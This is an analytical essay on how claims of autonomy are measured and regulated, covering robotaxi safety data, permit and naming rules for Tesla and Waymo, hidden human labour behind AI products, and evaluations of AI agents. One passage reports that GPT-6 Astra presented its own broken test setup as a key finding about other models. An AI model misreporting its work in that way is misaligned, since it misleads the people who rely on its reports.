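Critics have several reasonable objections to the method. Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Its taxis also drive some miles with nobody inside to hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has an occupant. However, the airbag figure does not depend on whether anyone is in the car, and it shows almost the same reduction.

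The average human driver is also an easy benchmark to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. I think the average is still the right benchmark for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, because it describes the traffic they join, but not for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a careful friend.

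Grzelewski also reported that David Zipper, who writes about transport policy, doubts comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers. The evidence is most clearly lacking on deaths. At the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in only about three over Waymo's whole distance, too few for a confident comparison. Crash statistics also leave out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus.

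Waymo produced its own figures, designing the method and choosing what to publish. But outsiders can check its crashes against NHTSA's file, and the main results would still hold after any one of these corrections.

### California's disengagement reports

Before any company had enough driverless miles to compare injuries, observers ranked self-driving programmes by disengagements, when a test driver took over or the system handed over control. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has collected these counts from companies testing on the state's roads since 2014. Journalists divided each company's test miles by its disengagements and published rankings of the results.

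A company's disengagement count depended heavily on what it considered reportable. The DMV's definition covers failures of the technology and takeovers required for safe operation, so the company decides whether a takeover was necessary. Google, whose project became Waymo, wrote in its first report that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, but it reported 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles.

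Apple's 2018 report shows how much the choice of which disengagements to count could matter. Counting nearly every takeover, Apple averaged about one mile between disengagements. From July it also counted "important" disengagements separately, and averaged about 2,000 miles between those.

Miles per disengagement also depended on the route. For example, software that needs a takeover every 10,000 miles on motorways and every 500 miles downtown would average about 3,400 miles per disengagement if nine tenths of its test miles were on motorways, but about 550 if nine tenths were downtown. A company could therefore improve its ranking by testing on easier roads, though it would learn less from those tests.

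Small disengagement counts made the rankings less reliable. Baidu, the Chinese technology company, went from about 206 miles per disengagement in 2018 to 18,050 in 2019, ahead of Waymo's 13,219. But Baidu had driven 108,300 miles with six disengagements, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million with 110. With six events, Baidu's true rate could plausibly have been between about 8,000 and 49,000 miles per disengagement, so the table could not show which company was ahead.

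The top-ranked companies also criticized disengagement counts. In early 2020 Cruise's Kyle Vogt called it a myth that disengagements showed whether a vehicle was ready for commercial use, and Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into its abilities. They were right about the measure, though they had an interest in escaping a public ranking. Counting disengagements could also make testing more dangerous, since a test driver who knows the company wants fewer of them may wait too long before taking the wheel.

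The reports also cover only testing, so they exclude a company's miles once it has permission to deploy its cars commercially. They exclude Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxis too, because Tesla runs them on FSD (Supervised), a driver-assistance system.

In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the annual disengagement count with reports on system failures that affect the driving, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck on the road. Companies testing in the state must also report, within ten days, any collision that causes damage or injury. Counting stuck vehicles would improve reporting on driverless fleets, which have no test driver to disengage the system and whose most common failure may be a car that stops safely but then cannot continue.

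## How regulators define self-driving and restrict the word

SAE relies on carmakers to state their cars' level of automation, but a government can refuse to accept their claims. Tesla runs its Robotaxi service in Texas and California under different rules. It sells rides with no employee in the car in Texas, but cannot do so in California, where a company must first show the state that its cars can drive themselves.

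### California's two sets of permits

In California, a company needs permission from two agencies to charge for driverless rides. The DMV decides whether the company's cars may drive themselves on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates charter cars and ride-hailing firms, decides whether the company may carry passengers in them. Both agencies call a car "autonomous" only if it can drive without a person controlling or monitoring it, which excludes Level 2 systems.

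The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. According to CalMatters, a DMV official told a legislative hearing in 2026 that 27 companies had permits to test with a driver, six to test without one, and three to deploy. Under rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, the maker of a car or other light vehicle must drive 50,000 test miles in each testing phase before applying for deployment. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

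The CPUC's permits depend on the DMV's. A company with only a CPUC pilot permit may carry passengers but not charge them (CPUC, 2022).

| Service | DMV permit | CPUC permit | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with a safety driver | Testing with a driver | Drivered Pilot | No |
| Trial without a driver | Driverless testing | Driverless Pilot | No |
| Commercial, with a safety driver | Deployment | Drivered Deployment | Yes |
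| Commercial, without a driver | Deployment | Driverless Deployment | Yes |
| Human driver using a Level 2 system | None | Ordinary charter permit | Yes |

Waymo gained permission in stages, first to charge for rides with a safety driver in February 2022 and then for driverless rides in August 2023. CPUC (2026) approved another Waymo filing under its deployment rules, effective 14 August 2026. The agencies can also withdraw permission. The DMV suspended Cruise in October 2023, and CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, a table of permit holders, lists Cruise's deployment permit as suspended.

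Tesla's Bay Area service belongs in the last row. Tesla obtained a charter permit in March 2025, the kind any limousine company gets, according to Electrek. The CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking*, which began a review of the rules in 2025, explains that a Level 2 car neither needs nor qualifies for a DMV autonomous vehicle permit. Such a car therefore falls outside the CPUC's autonomous vehicle programme too, so the charter permit was enough.

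Tesla has reached only the first stage of the DMV's permit process. CBT News reported that it held just the entry-level permit and had logged no autonomous test miles in the state in 2025 and 562 since 2016. In October, California DMV (2026) still listed Tesla among the 26 companies that may test with a driver. In November, Motorhead noted that Waymo and Zoox could sell driverless rides in California but Tesla could not.

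When Taneja told investors in 2025 that Tesla kept a driver in its Bay Area cars "due to regulations", he was right about the law. But the state had already given Tesla a testing permit, which it did not use that year. By October 2025 its Bay Area cars had driven more than a million miles with employees at the wheel, 20 times the distance that California now requires for the first phase. Tesla logged none of it as autonomous testing. Calling the system Level 2 let Tesla charge fares immediately, but it meant that Tesla built no record towards a driverless permit. Its directors would have to weigh that choice if Musk cited California's rules as a "Covered Event" under his pay agreement.

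### The case over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California also bars manufacturers from advertising a vehicle for sale or lease as autonomous unless the vehicle meets the legal definition and the manufacturer holds the right permit, under a DMV regulation, California Code of Regulations' *Statements About Autonomous Technology*. California Legislature's *SB 1398* (2022) added a rule against naming or describing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead "a reasonable person" to believe that it makes the car autonomous. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, and The Truth About Cars' *California Law Bans OEMs From False Self-Driving Claims* presented it as a response to Tesla's use of "Full Self-Driving".

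From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles then, and still could not in December 2025. The California DMV filed accusations against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in November 2023. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that both names were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

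Tesla argued, as part of its defence, that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) compared this to asking for a statute of limitations on misleading the public. A regulator that tolerates a name for years gives the company some reason to think it lawful, but the delay doesn't correct a buyer's false belief about the car. The judge placed Tesla's choice of names in "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies deceiving buyers through deliberate ambiguity.

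The judge proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence. It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" to market cars in California and so avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

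The remedy was a change of wording, made nearly five years after the advertisements that prompted the case. Tesla did not lose a day of sales, and it kept the words "Full Self-Driving", adding a qualifier in brackets that contradicts them.

### Whether a supervised taxi may be called a robotaxi

Both of California's specific rules on names cover cars and their features, but "Robotaxi" is the name of a service that sells rides to passengers in the Bay Area. In January 2026 the CPUC asked companies whether it should set requirements for service names and marketing terms such as "robotaxi" and "self-driving", to avoid misleading passengers.

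In its reply, Waymo (2026) proposed barring companies that use Level 2 cars from calling their service "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". It also wanted these companies to tell riders that the driver must watch the road constantly, and to get riders' consent before every trip. Uber had earlier asked for rules against misleading claims. Both companies have a commercial interest in such rules, since Waymo competes with Tesla and Uber offers Waymo's cars in its app.

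Tesla (2026) called the naming proposal "wholly unnecessary". It supported telling riders in advance that a driver might use a Level 2 system, and said California customers already learn this when they sign up. But it argued that state law already prohibits misleading advertising, that the DMV can enforce that law, and that the CPUC has no power over the marketing of cars that are not autonomous. The filing is dated 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV confirmed that Tesla had dropped "Autopilot" under threat of suspension.

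That case shows that the DMV can act against a misleading name, but that doing so can take years. Of the provisions Tesla listed, the DMV's regulation covers advertising for the sale or lease of a vehicle, so it may not apply to a taxi service. The general consumer laws would apply, and breaking them can lead to fines, damages or up to six months in jail. But under those laws someone has to prove that "Robotaxi" is misleading, whereas under Waymo's proposal the CPUC would need to prove only that the cars were Level 2.

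Waymo also wanted services that use Level 2 cars to file the same quarterly reports on trips, mileage and incidents that autonomous services must file. Tesla (2025) replied that this would "conflate distinct technologies" and burden the CPUC with "voluminous data of little value". Tesla's argument is consistent with the law but conflicts with its branding. The company uses a name that suggests a driverless car, yet because its cars have drivers, it reports less than companies whose cars are driverless.

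Tesla had a better argument after a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars normally treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The requests overwhelmed the staff, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo disclosed that its cars in the affected area had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that they could not end without outside help, under the CPUC's definition. It said that some had other causes, such as congestion. Tesla wrote that its cars completed every ride that day. A human driver was plainly useful, and a passenger might reasonably have preferred the Tesla, but that is a reason to tell passengers which kind of service they are booking.

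Waymo, however, opposed requiring companies, including itself, to publish their operating domains during the pilot stage or whenever they later change them. Without that disclosure, a company can announce a milestone without revealing how large its domain is.

The CPUC has not settled what Level 2 services may be called. Its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), published on 4 September for a vote in October at the earliest, covers permits, airports, operating domains and vehicles built without driver's controls, but not Level 2 services or their names. It leaves the wider proceeding open.

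### Texas and the company's own statement

Under Texas's earlier law, an owner could choose whether to identify a vehicle to the state as automated, and Tesla launched Robotaxi in Austin while that law applied. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, now requires a company to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) before it carries passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. TxDMV had begun enforcing the law by 2 June 2026, when it also opened an online process for public complaints, according to its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

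Texas law uses the levels in SAE's 2021 standard and defines an automated vehicle as one capable of Level 4 or Level 5. A company that applies therefore declares that its vehicles are at least Level 4. *Tesla Self-Certifies Level 4 Autonomous Vehicles in Texas* reports that Tesla made this declaration for its own vehicles, while customers' cars remained Level 2.

The applicant, or the manufacturer, must state in writing that each vehicle:

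- can obey traffic law
- has a recording device
- complies with federal safety standards
- can reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails
- has registration, title and insurance

The applicant must also certify that it has given the state's public safety department a plan for police, firefighters and ambulance crews, including how to contact the company's staff and tow the car.

The department verifies that the application meets these requirements and then "shall approve" it. The law does not require test miles, crash rates or a demonstration drive. For a Cybercab, the statement about federal standards covers the same point NHTSA has been questioning Tesla about. The Office of the Texas Governor reviewed the draft application rules in 2025 because they might keep competitors out of the market, which suggests the state worried about requiring too much.

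An authorisation never expires, but the department can suspend it if the company fails to keep its documents up to date. The department can also act when a vehicle is unsafe and endangers the public, which TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* describes as having caused or being likely to cause serious bodily injury. In that case, it must first give the company time to correct the problem and certify that it has done so. If the company contests a suspension and the state does not hold a hearing within 60 days, the authorisation is reinstated automatically.

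Texas relies on the company to judge whether its fleet has reached Level 4. This is a sensible way to get a new industry onto the road, and it leaves a clear record of what each company promised, but it makes a Texas authorisation weak evidence that the fleet has reached that level. A milestone that required "state approval for driverless operation" would mean much more in California than in Texas.

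Texas law defines a "human driver" as a person in the vehicle who controls all or part of the driving task, which includes monitoring the road. Musk's pay agreement does not define the term. A safety monitor with a stop button arguably fits the Texas definition, so Texas could treat a monitored car as having a driver while Tesla's directors are free to count the same car as having none. Neither the Texas definition nor the pay agreement covers a person who drives the car from an office.

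The authorisation rules do not restrict what a company may call its service. A Texan who thinks a name is deceptive would have to rely on the state's general law against deceptive trade practices.

### Great Britain's test for self-driving

The UK Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, which sets a legal test for self-driving. A feature passes if its maker intends it to let the vehicle travel autonomously and the vehicle can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

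Under the Act, this condition also covers people outside the vehicle. If an employee in an office watches the road through the car's cameras, ready to brake, the car is not travelling autonomously. It may still count as autonomous if the employee only provides guidance when the car signals for help. The distinction is very close to SAE's between remote driving and remote assistance, but in Britain a minister applies it, and a company cannot settle the matter by describing its intentions.

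The transport secretary authorises vehicles, and a company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government must write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, which Waymo and Tesla use in their comparisons.

The Act lets ministers reserve particular words and symbols for authorised vehicles, and a business commits an offence if it uses one to promote any other vehicle. A business also commits an offence if its communications are likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. This second offence does not depend on a list of terms, so a company could not avoid it by inventing a new one.

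The British government consulted in summer 2025 on which terms to reserve. It planned to allow small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026 and to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. Britain's definition is the strictest of the four, but it has the least experience applying it.

### China's limits on advertising

China's ministry of industry tightened its control of advertising in April 2025, weeks after three people died in a crash involving a Xiaomi SU7 with driver assistance in use. Reuters reported that officials had told carmakers at a meeting not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver-assistance systems.

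On 21 May 2026, Tesla listed China among the markets for FSD (Supervised), although the features were still waiting for a wider release. Tesla China then renamed the product "Tesla assisted driving", as 刘 reports, and kept the price at 64,000 yuan. The new name is accurate and contains neither "full" nor "self", whereas the English name still needs "(Supervised)" to correct it.

A company can change its own label more easily than it can change the words the public uses. 刘's article, written months after the change, still explains FSD with a Chinese phrase meaning "completely automatic driving".

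China regulates vehicle approval separately from advertising. Since late 2023, carmakers have been able to apply to a national pilot for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. The pilot involves product tests, a safety assessment and restricted use on public roads. City governments license robotaxi trials in their own territory. Tesla's supervised system also needs permission. Musk expected approval in February 2026, and on 3 December he hoped to get it by the end of the month.

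### Who certifies, on what evidence, and under what name

| Place | Who decides that a car drives itself | Evidence | Control of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The DMV, then the CPUC for passenger service | Test miles and a safety case | Specific rules for selling cars, an open question for rides |
| Texas | The company, in a statement to the state | Written statements and an emergency plan | No special rule for services |
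| Great Britain | The transport secretary | Proof of safe and legal driving without a person monitoring | Reserved terms, and an offence of confusing users |
| China | The ministry of industry for vehicles, cities for taxi trials | Product tests, safety assessment and limited road use | Ministry bars terms in advertisements for driver assistance |

A state can have strict certification rules but loose naming rules. California requires evidence before it allows a driverless taxi, but a company whose taxis have drivers may still call its service Robotaxi while the CPUC considers the matter. Forecasters there can avoid this error by checking the permit rather than relying on the name. In Texas, even the permit shows little beyond the company's own claim, so an observer has to look at the service itself, including what its remote staff do.

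In every jurisdiction, a permit is limited evidence of how widely a company operates or how good its system is. A company can hold a deployment permit and run only ten cars, and a company with a good system may lack a permit because it has not applied.

### What drivers infer from a product's name

Researchers have mostly studied names by asking people what they would feel safe doing. For *What's in a Name?*, Eric Teoh (2020) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on the names of five Level 2 systems, without mentioning the brands. When asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names, which included Super Cruise. The names misled people about both systems, because Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and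 Autopilot does not.

Most of these people had never used the systems, so the survey measures first impressions. In an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Jeremiah Singer and James Jenness (2020) taught 90 people to use one real system and then had them drive with it. Half learned to call it "AutonoDrive" from a briefing that stressed its abilities, and the others learned to call it "DriveAssist" from one that stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group ended up more confident in what the system could do. Because the name and the briefing changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects, though a carmaker's marketing also combines the two.

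Experience with a system may affect how drivers treat it more than its name does. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues (2022), also at the Insurance Institute, surveyed regular users of three systems. About 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. "Super Cruise" sounds less like a self-driving car than "Autopilot" does, but its drivers can ride for miles without touching the wheel. The groups also bought different cars and may have differed in other ways.

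The studies suggest that a name can shift what people expect of a system before they know it well, but they do not measure whether changing a name prevents crashes. They are also about drivers, who can cause a crash by trusting a system too much. A passenger in a Bay Area Robotaxi isn't driving, so a misleading name there does less harm to the safety of the ride than to people who judge Tesla's progress by it, such as investors and forecasters.

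### The case against strict naming rules

Tesla raised a constitutional objection in the DMV's case, arguing that the laws the department relied on violated its right to free speech. American courts give commercial advertising some protection, but the Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980) that misleading advertising has none. In *In re R.M.J.* (1982), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the court held that a state may not ban words that are only potentially misleading if the advertiser could present them without deceiving anyone. On that reasoning, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is easier to defend than "Full Self-Driving Capability". A list of reserved words like Britain's would be harder to defend in the United States.

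One objection to rules for Level 2 services is that they could discourage companies from using helpful technology. Tesla (2025) warned the CPUC that restrictions would sacrifice safety benefits and push investment elsewhere. The objection has some merit against reporting duties, which cost money, but much less against a rule on names. Tesla could change the name and run all its Bay Area cars exactly as it does now, just as it used another name for FSD in China.

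A rule on names can still be unfair. If a state reserved "self-driving" for companies with deployment permits, a start-up testing a true Level 4 car could not describe its product accurately, leaving the most attractive word to established companies. California's rule for car features avoids this because it depends on what a reasonable person would believe. But regulators and companies must then argue over that belief in each case, as the DMV and Tesla did for two years.

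Opponents also point out that drivers already receive instructions to supervise. Tesla's system includes the warning in its name, and its California riders accept terms that identify the system as Level 2. Such warnings help people who read them, but they reach only customers, while the name also appears in headlines, investor letters and forecasts.

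## The same problem in claims about other AI products

No agency licenses drive-through ordering systems or shopping apps as automatic, so the companies that sell them choose how to describe the automation and which figures to report. At least one company claimed its product replaced human workers while people abroad processed most of its orders, and US prosecutors have accused another company's founder of much the same thing.

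### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company in California, told investors in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that its drive-through system, Presto Voice, eliminated human order taking. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the US Securities and Exchange Commission order that settled the case, software turned the customer's speech into text and showed it to a worker, often in the Philippines or India, who entered the order. The software then read a confirmation back to the customer. In the first version of Presto's own technology, a worker had to enter every order. A newer version, which Presto began testing at a few restaurants in June 2023, still needed a worker about 70% of the time.

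Presto also told investors that the system had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so an order that someone in the Philippines entered from start to finish still counted as one without intervention. Similarly, Musk's pay agreement rules out only a human driver inside the car.

The figure could help a restaurant owner plan shifts, since it showed how often employees would have to take orders themselves. But investors wanted to know whether Presto could add restaurants without adding workers, and the figure didn't measure that.

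In October 2022 a Presto executive warned colleagues against using the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another complained that the company was reporting high accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Investors learned the truth in stages, after Presto found out that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 the company disclosed that it used off-site workers. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed their help, and an analyst who covered the stock learned only then how much of the work people were doing. In December Presto explained that the 70% came from the few restaurants testing the newer version. Workers handled every order at most of the others. The November correction had also misled investors, because its figure came from the restaurants where the software worked best.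 Presto also disclosed that its average non-intervention rate, by its own definition, was 85%.

Presto had raised about $65 million in two offerings during the period. The SEC ordered the company to stop breaking the law but did not fine it, citing Presto's financial condition among other reasons. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. A group led by Remus Capital bought its assets in December 2024 and kept the product (Mira, 2025, *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*).

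### The shopping app Nate

Nate's app offered online shoppers a single button that would complete a purchase by filling in their address and card details. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the indictment of its founder, Albert Saniger, on charges of misleading investors about the app's AI (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). He had raised more than $40 million.

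Prosecutors said the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", PhilSTAR Life reported. According to the indictment, as quoted by GMA Network, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand, and Saniger later added bots to work alongside them. The case appeared to be undecided in December 2026, with no plea or verdict reported, so these remain allegations.

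Shoppers could not have detected any of this, because the parcel arrived after one tap whether software or a person typed in the address. Investors needed to know the automation rate, and prosecutors say Saniger hid it from them and from most of his employees, calling it a trade secret. Waymo also treats detailed figures on its remote staff's work as trade secrets. Nothing suggests that Waymo is hiding anything comparable, but honest and dishonest companies can give the same reason for withholding a number.

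### Amazon's shops without checkouts

Amazon's Just Walk Out technology lets customers take goods from the shelves and leave without stopping at a till. Sensors record what they take, and Amazon bills them for it. In May 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon used human reviewers in India and had more than 1,000 people on this work in mid-2022.

Nearly a year later, a cruder version of the story went viral. In that version, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports*, people in India watched shoppers remotely, as if Amazon had merely moved its cashiers off-site. Amazon called these reports erroneous. It said its staff annotated data, which most AI systems learn from to improve. The Information complained that others had distorted its story.

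*Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, a Telecoms.com news article, suggested that people may have reviewed videos after a visit to make sure the bill was right. Whether the checkout counts as automated depends on what the reviewers decided. The shop would run without staff who label old footage to help train the next version of the software, but staff who settle what goes on a customer's bill are doing part of a cashier's job, even if they do it an hour later.

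The figure of 1,000 people does not separate these two kinds of work. The share of bills that a person had to correct would, as the number of requests answered by remote staff per thousand miles would for a robotaxi. The Amazon case is weaker evidence of hidden labour than Presto's, because it rests on press reports that Amazon disputes. It also shows that critics can exaggerate, since a shop can have reviewers and still be largely automatic, just as a Level 4 car can have remote staff.

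### Microsoft, OpenAI and the definition of AGI

Companies can also write an AI milestone into a contract, as Tesla did for Musk. Microsoft's investment gave it rights to OpenAI's technology, and some of those rights would end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. TechRadar called the original clause vague and said only OpenAI could trigger it. Press reports in late 2024 described a more precise test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit.

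Profit is a poor proxy for general intelligence, although it appeals to contract drafters because accountants can measure it. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising alongside a mediocre chatbot, or lose money on a system that matched people at everything. The reported wording also depended on what the systems *could* earn, which left room for argument over a forecast.

Declaring AGI early would have helped OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, according to a history of the clause by the software developer Simon Willison. Tesla's agreement has no such panel, although its shareholders would also lose if the directors counted cars that didn't qualify.

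Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. On 27 April they amended their agreement again, removing the clause and letting OpenAI sell its services through any cloud provider (Foley (2026), *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, the newsletter Latent Space reported. Under the October 2025 terms, the panel would have had to check a formal declaration by OpenAI, but by September no contract required a check.

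### An AI engineer and who checks its work

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said the model could help users "autonomously install and test software". Latent Space, which had early access, concluded that Astra belonged to a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers".

The description leaves out what the human engineers did. They might have set a goal in the morning and accepted the finished program at night, or read every line and sent most attempts back. Latent Space reported using more than 20 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Like a robotaxi company's total mileage, that number measures how much the system ran, not how often somebody stepped in. OpenAI's own results suggest that people would need to step in. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, which leaves a person to find and fix the errors behind the lost marks.

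The freelance marketplace Upwork did measure what human help added. Its agents finished between 4% and 68% of the simplest jobs they received, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. Feedback from a senior expert raised the completion rate but took much more human time, and it never made the agents reliable across all the jobs. Upwork had chosen simple jobs, so results would probably be worse for most work on its site.

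Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks that its own employees do, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) described the test in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch's staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

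The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, Astra gave the tested models so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. A careless reader would have missed the mistake, so the person checking the work needed to know nearly as much as the person who would otherwise have done it.

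Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and Astra nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but on Epoch's own work Fable 5.2 scored 82% and Astra 65%.

A developer could use the same results to truthfully advertise that its model "meets 82% of a professional standard" even if the model had not completed a single acceptable piece of work. The Remote Labor Index avoids this by counting only whole freelance projects done to a professional standard. According to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, the best agents completed 2.5% of projects in late 2025 and still under 5% by mid-2026. Stronger models have come out since.

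Epoch's result of no acceptable tasks excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed before publishing in October because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, the models will always fail everything that remains. Epoch disclosed the removal, so readers can allow for it. Its test is also small, and its graders judged work partly by one organisation's house style. Even so, the test is better evidence about autonomous work than the index, because people inspected finished work and decided whether they would have used it.

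### A threshold that a developer may prefer not to reach

A safety threshold can reverse the incentive in Musk's pay agreement, because a developer that crosses one may have to take extra precautions and face harder questions from the public. The safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up.

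In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that Anthropic's February report on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report's finding about what the models could do rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and METR's earlier research had shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

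Anthropic's next report, in August, acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products, but Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research (summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The share of code is a weak proxy for research speed. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, argues that a rise in code output overstates the gain. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes instantaneous, the other half still takes as long as before, so the research can go at most twice as fast.

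METR then sent staff into Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, from August to late October, to interview employees and study internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

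In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought that the August report had understated the acceleration and that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's earlier view may still be consistent with the public figures, because the two organisations measured "twice as fast" against different baselines. Anthropic compared its pace with that of a hypothetical company that had no AI help. METR compared it with Anthropic's own pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers already had some AI help. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace would have reached 1.18 without the additional AI help, so that help multiplied it by about 1.6. Including the help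 that researchers had before October 2025 would bring the total closer to two, and perhaps past it.

But METR did not rely on those figures alone. It disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the information could speed up other AI developers, is plausible and better than Tesla's reason for withholding its crash narratives. METR also listed the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still cannot check METR's judgement.

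On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had already written that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

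Acting on expected progress is more cautious than waiting for proof, because a company that waits may take its precautions too late. But the wording also let Anthropic accept the threshold without conceding that its July models had crossed it, the point METR had raised. Anthropic also had some incentives not to delay. Companies selling shares can be sued for understating their risks, and some investors would welcome news of rapid progress.

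### What carries over from robotaxis

In the robotaxi, Presto and Nate cases, people could do the work from places the public figures did not cover. The company also held the only complete records, and outsiders got them only if someone with legal power or special access asked for them.

A robotaxi is harder to fake than Presto's automated order-taking. Presto's customers could wait a few seconds while a distant worker typed, so people could do the whole job unnoticed, and a correct hamburger order was hardly any evidence that software took it. A remote driver cannot safely do the whole job in fast traffic because of the signal delay. A taxi that crosses a city at normal speed with nobody aboard and no car following it is therefore good evidence that software is doing most of the driving.

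Self-driving companies can also describe their systems using SAE's levels, which some states write into law. Sellers of AI agents have no equally established scale, so "autonomous" can describe a program that works unsupervised for a day or one whose user approves each step. NHTSA collects crash reports, but no comparable agency collects reports of the mistakes that people quietly correct in an AI agent's work. Presto's case reached the SEC because the company had sold securities. A private firm that misled only its customers would have faced different laws and perhaps less scrutiny.

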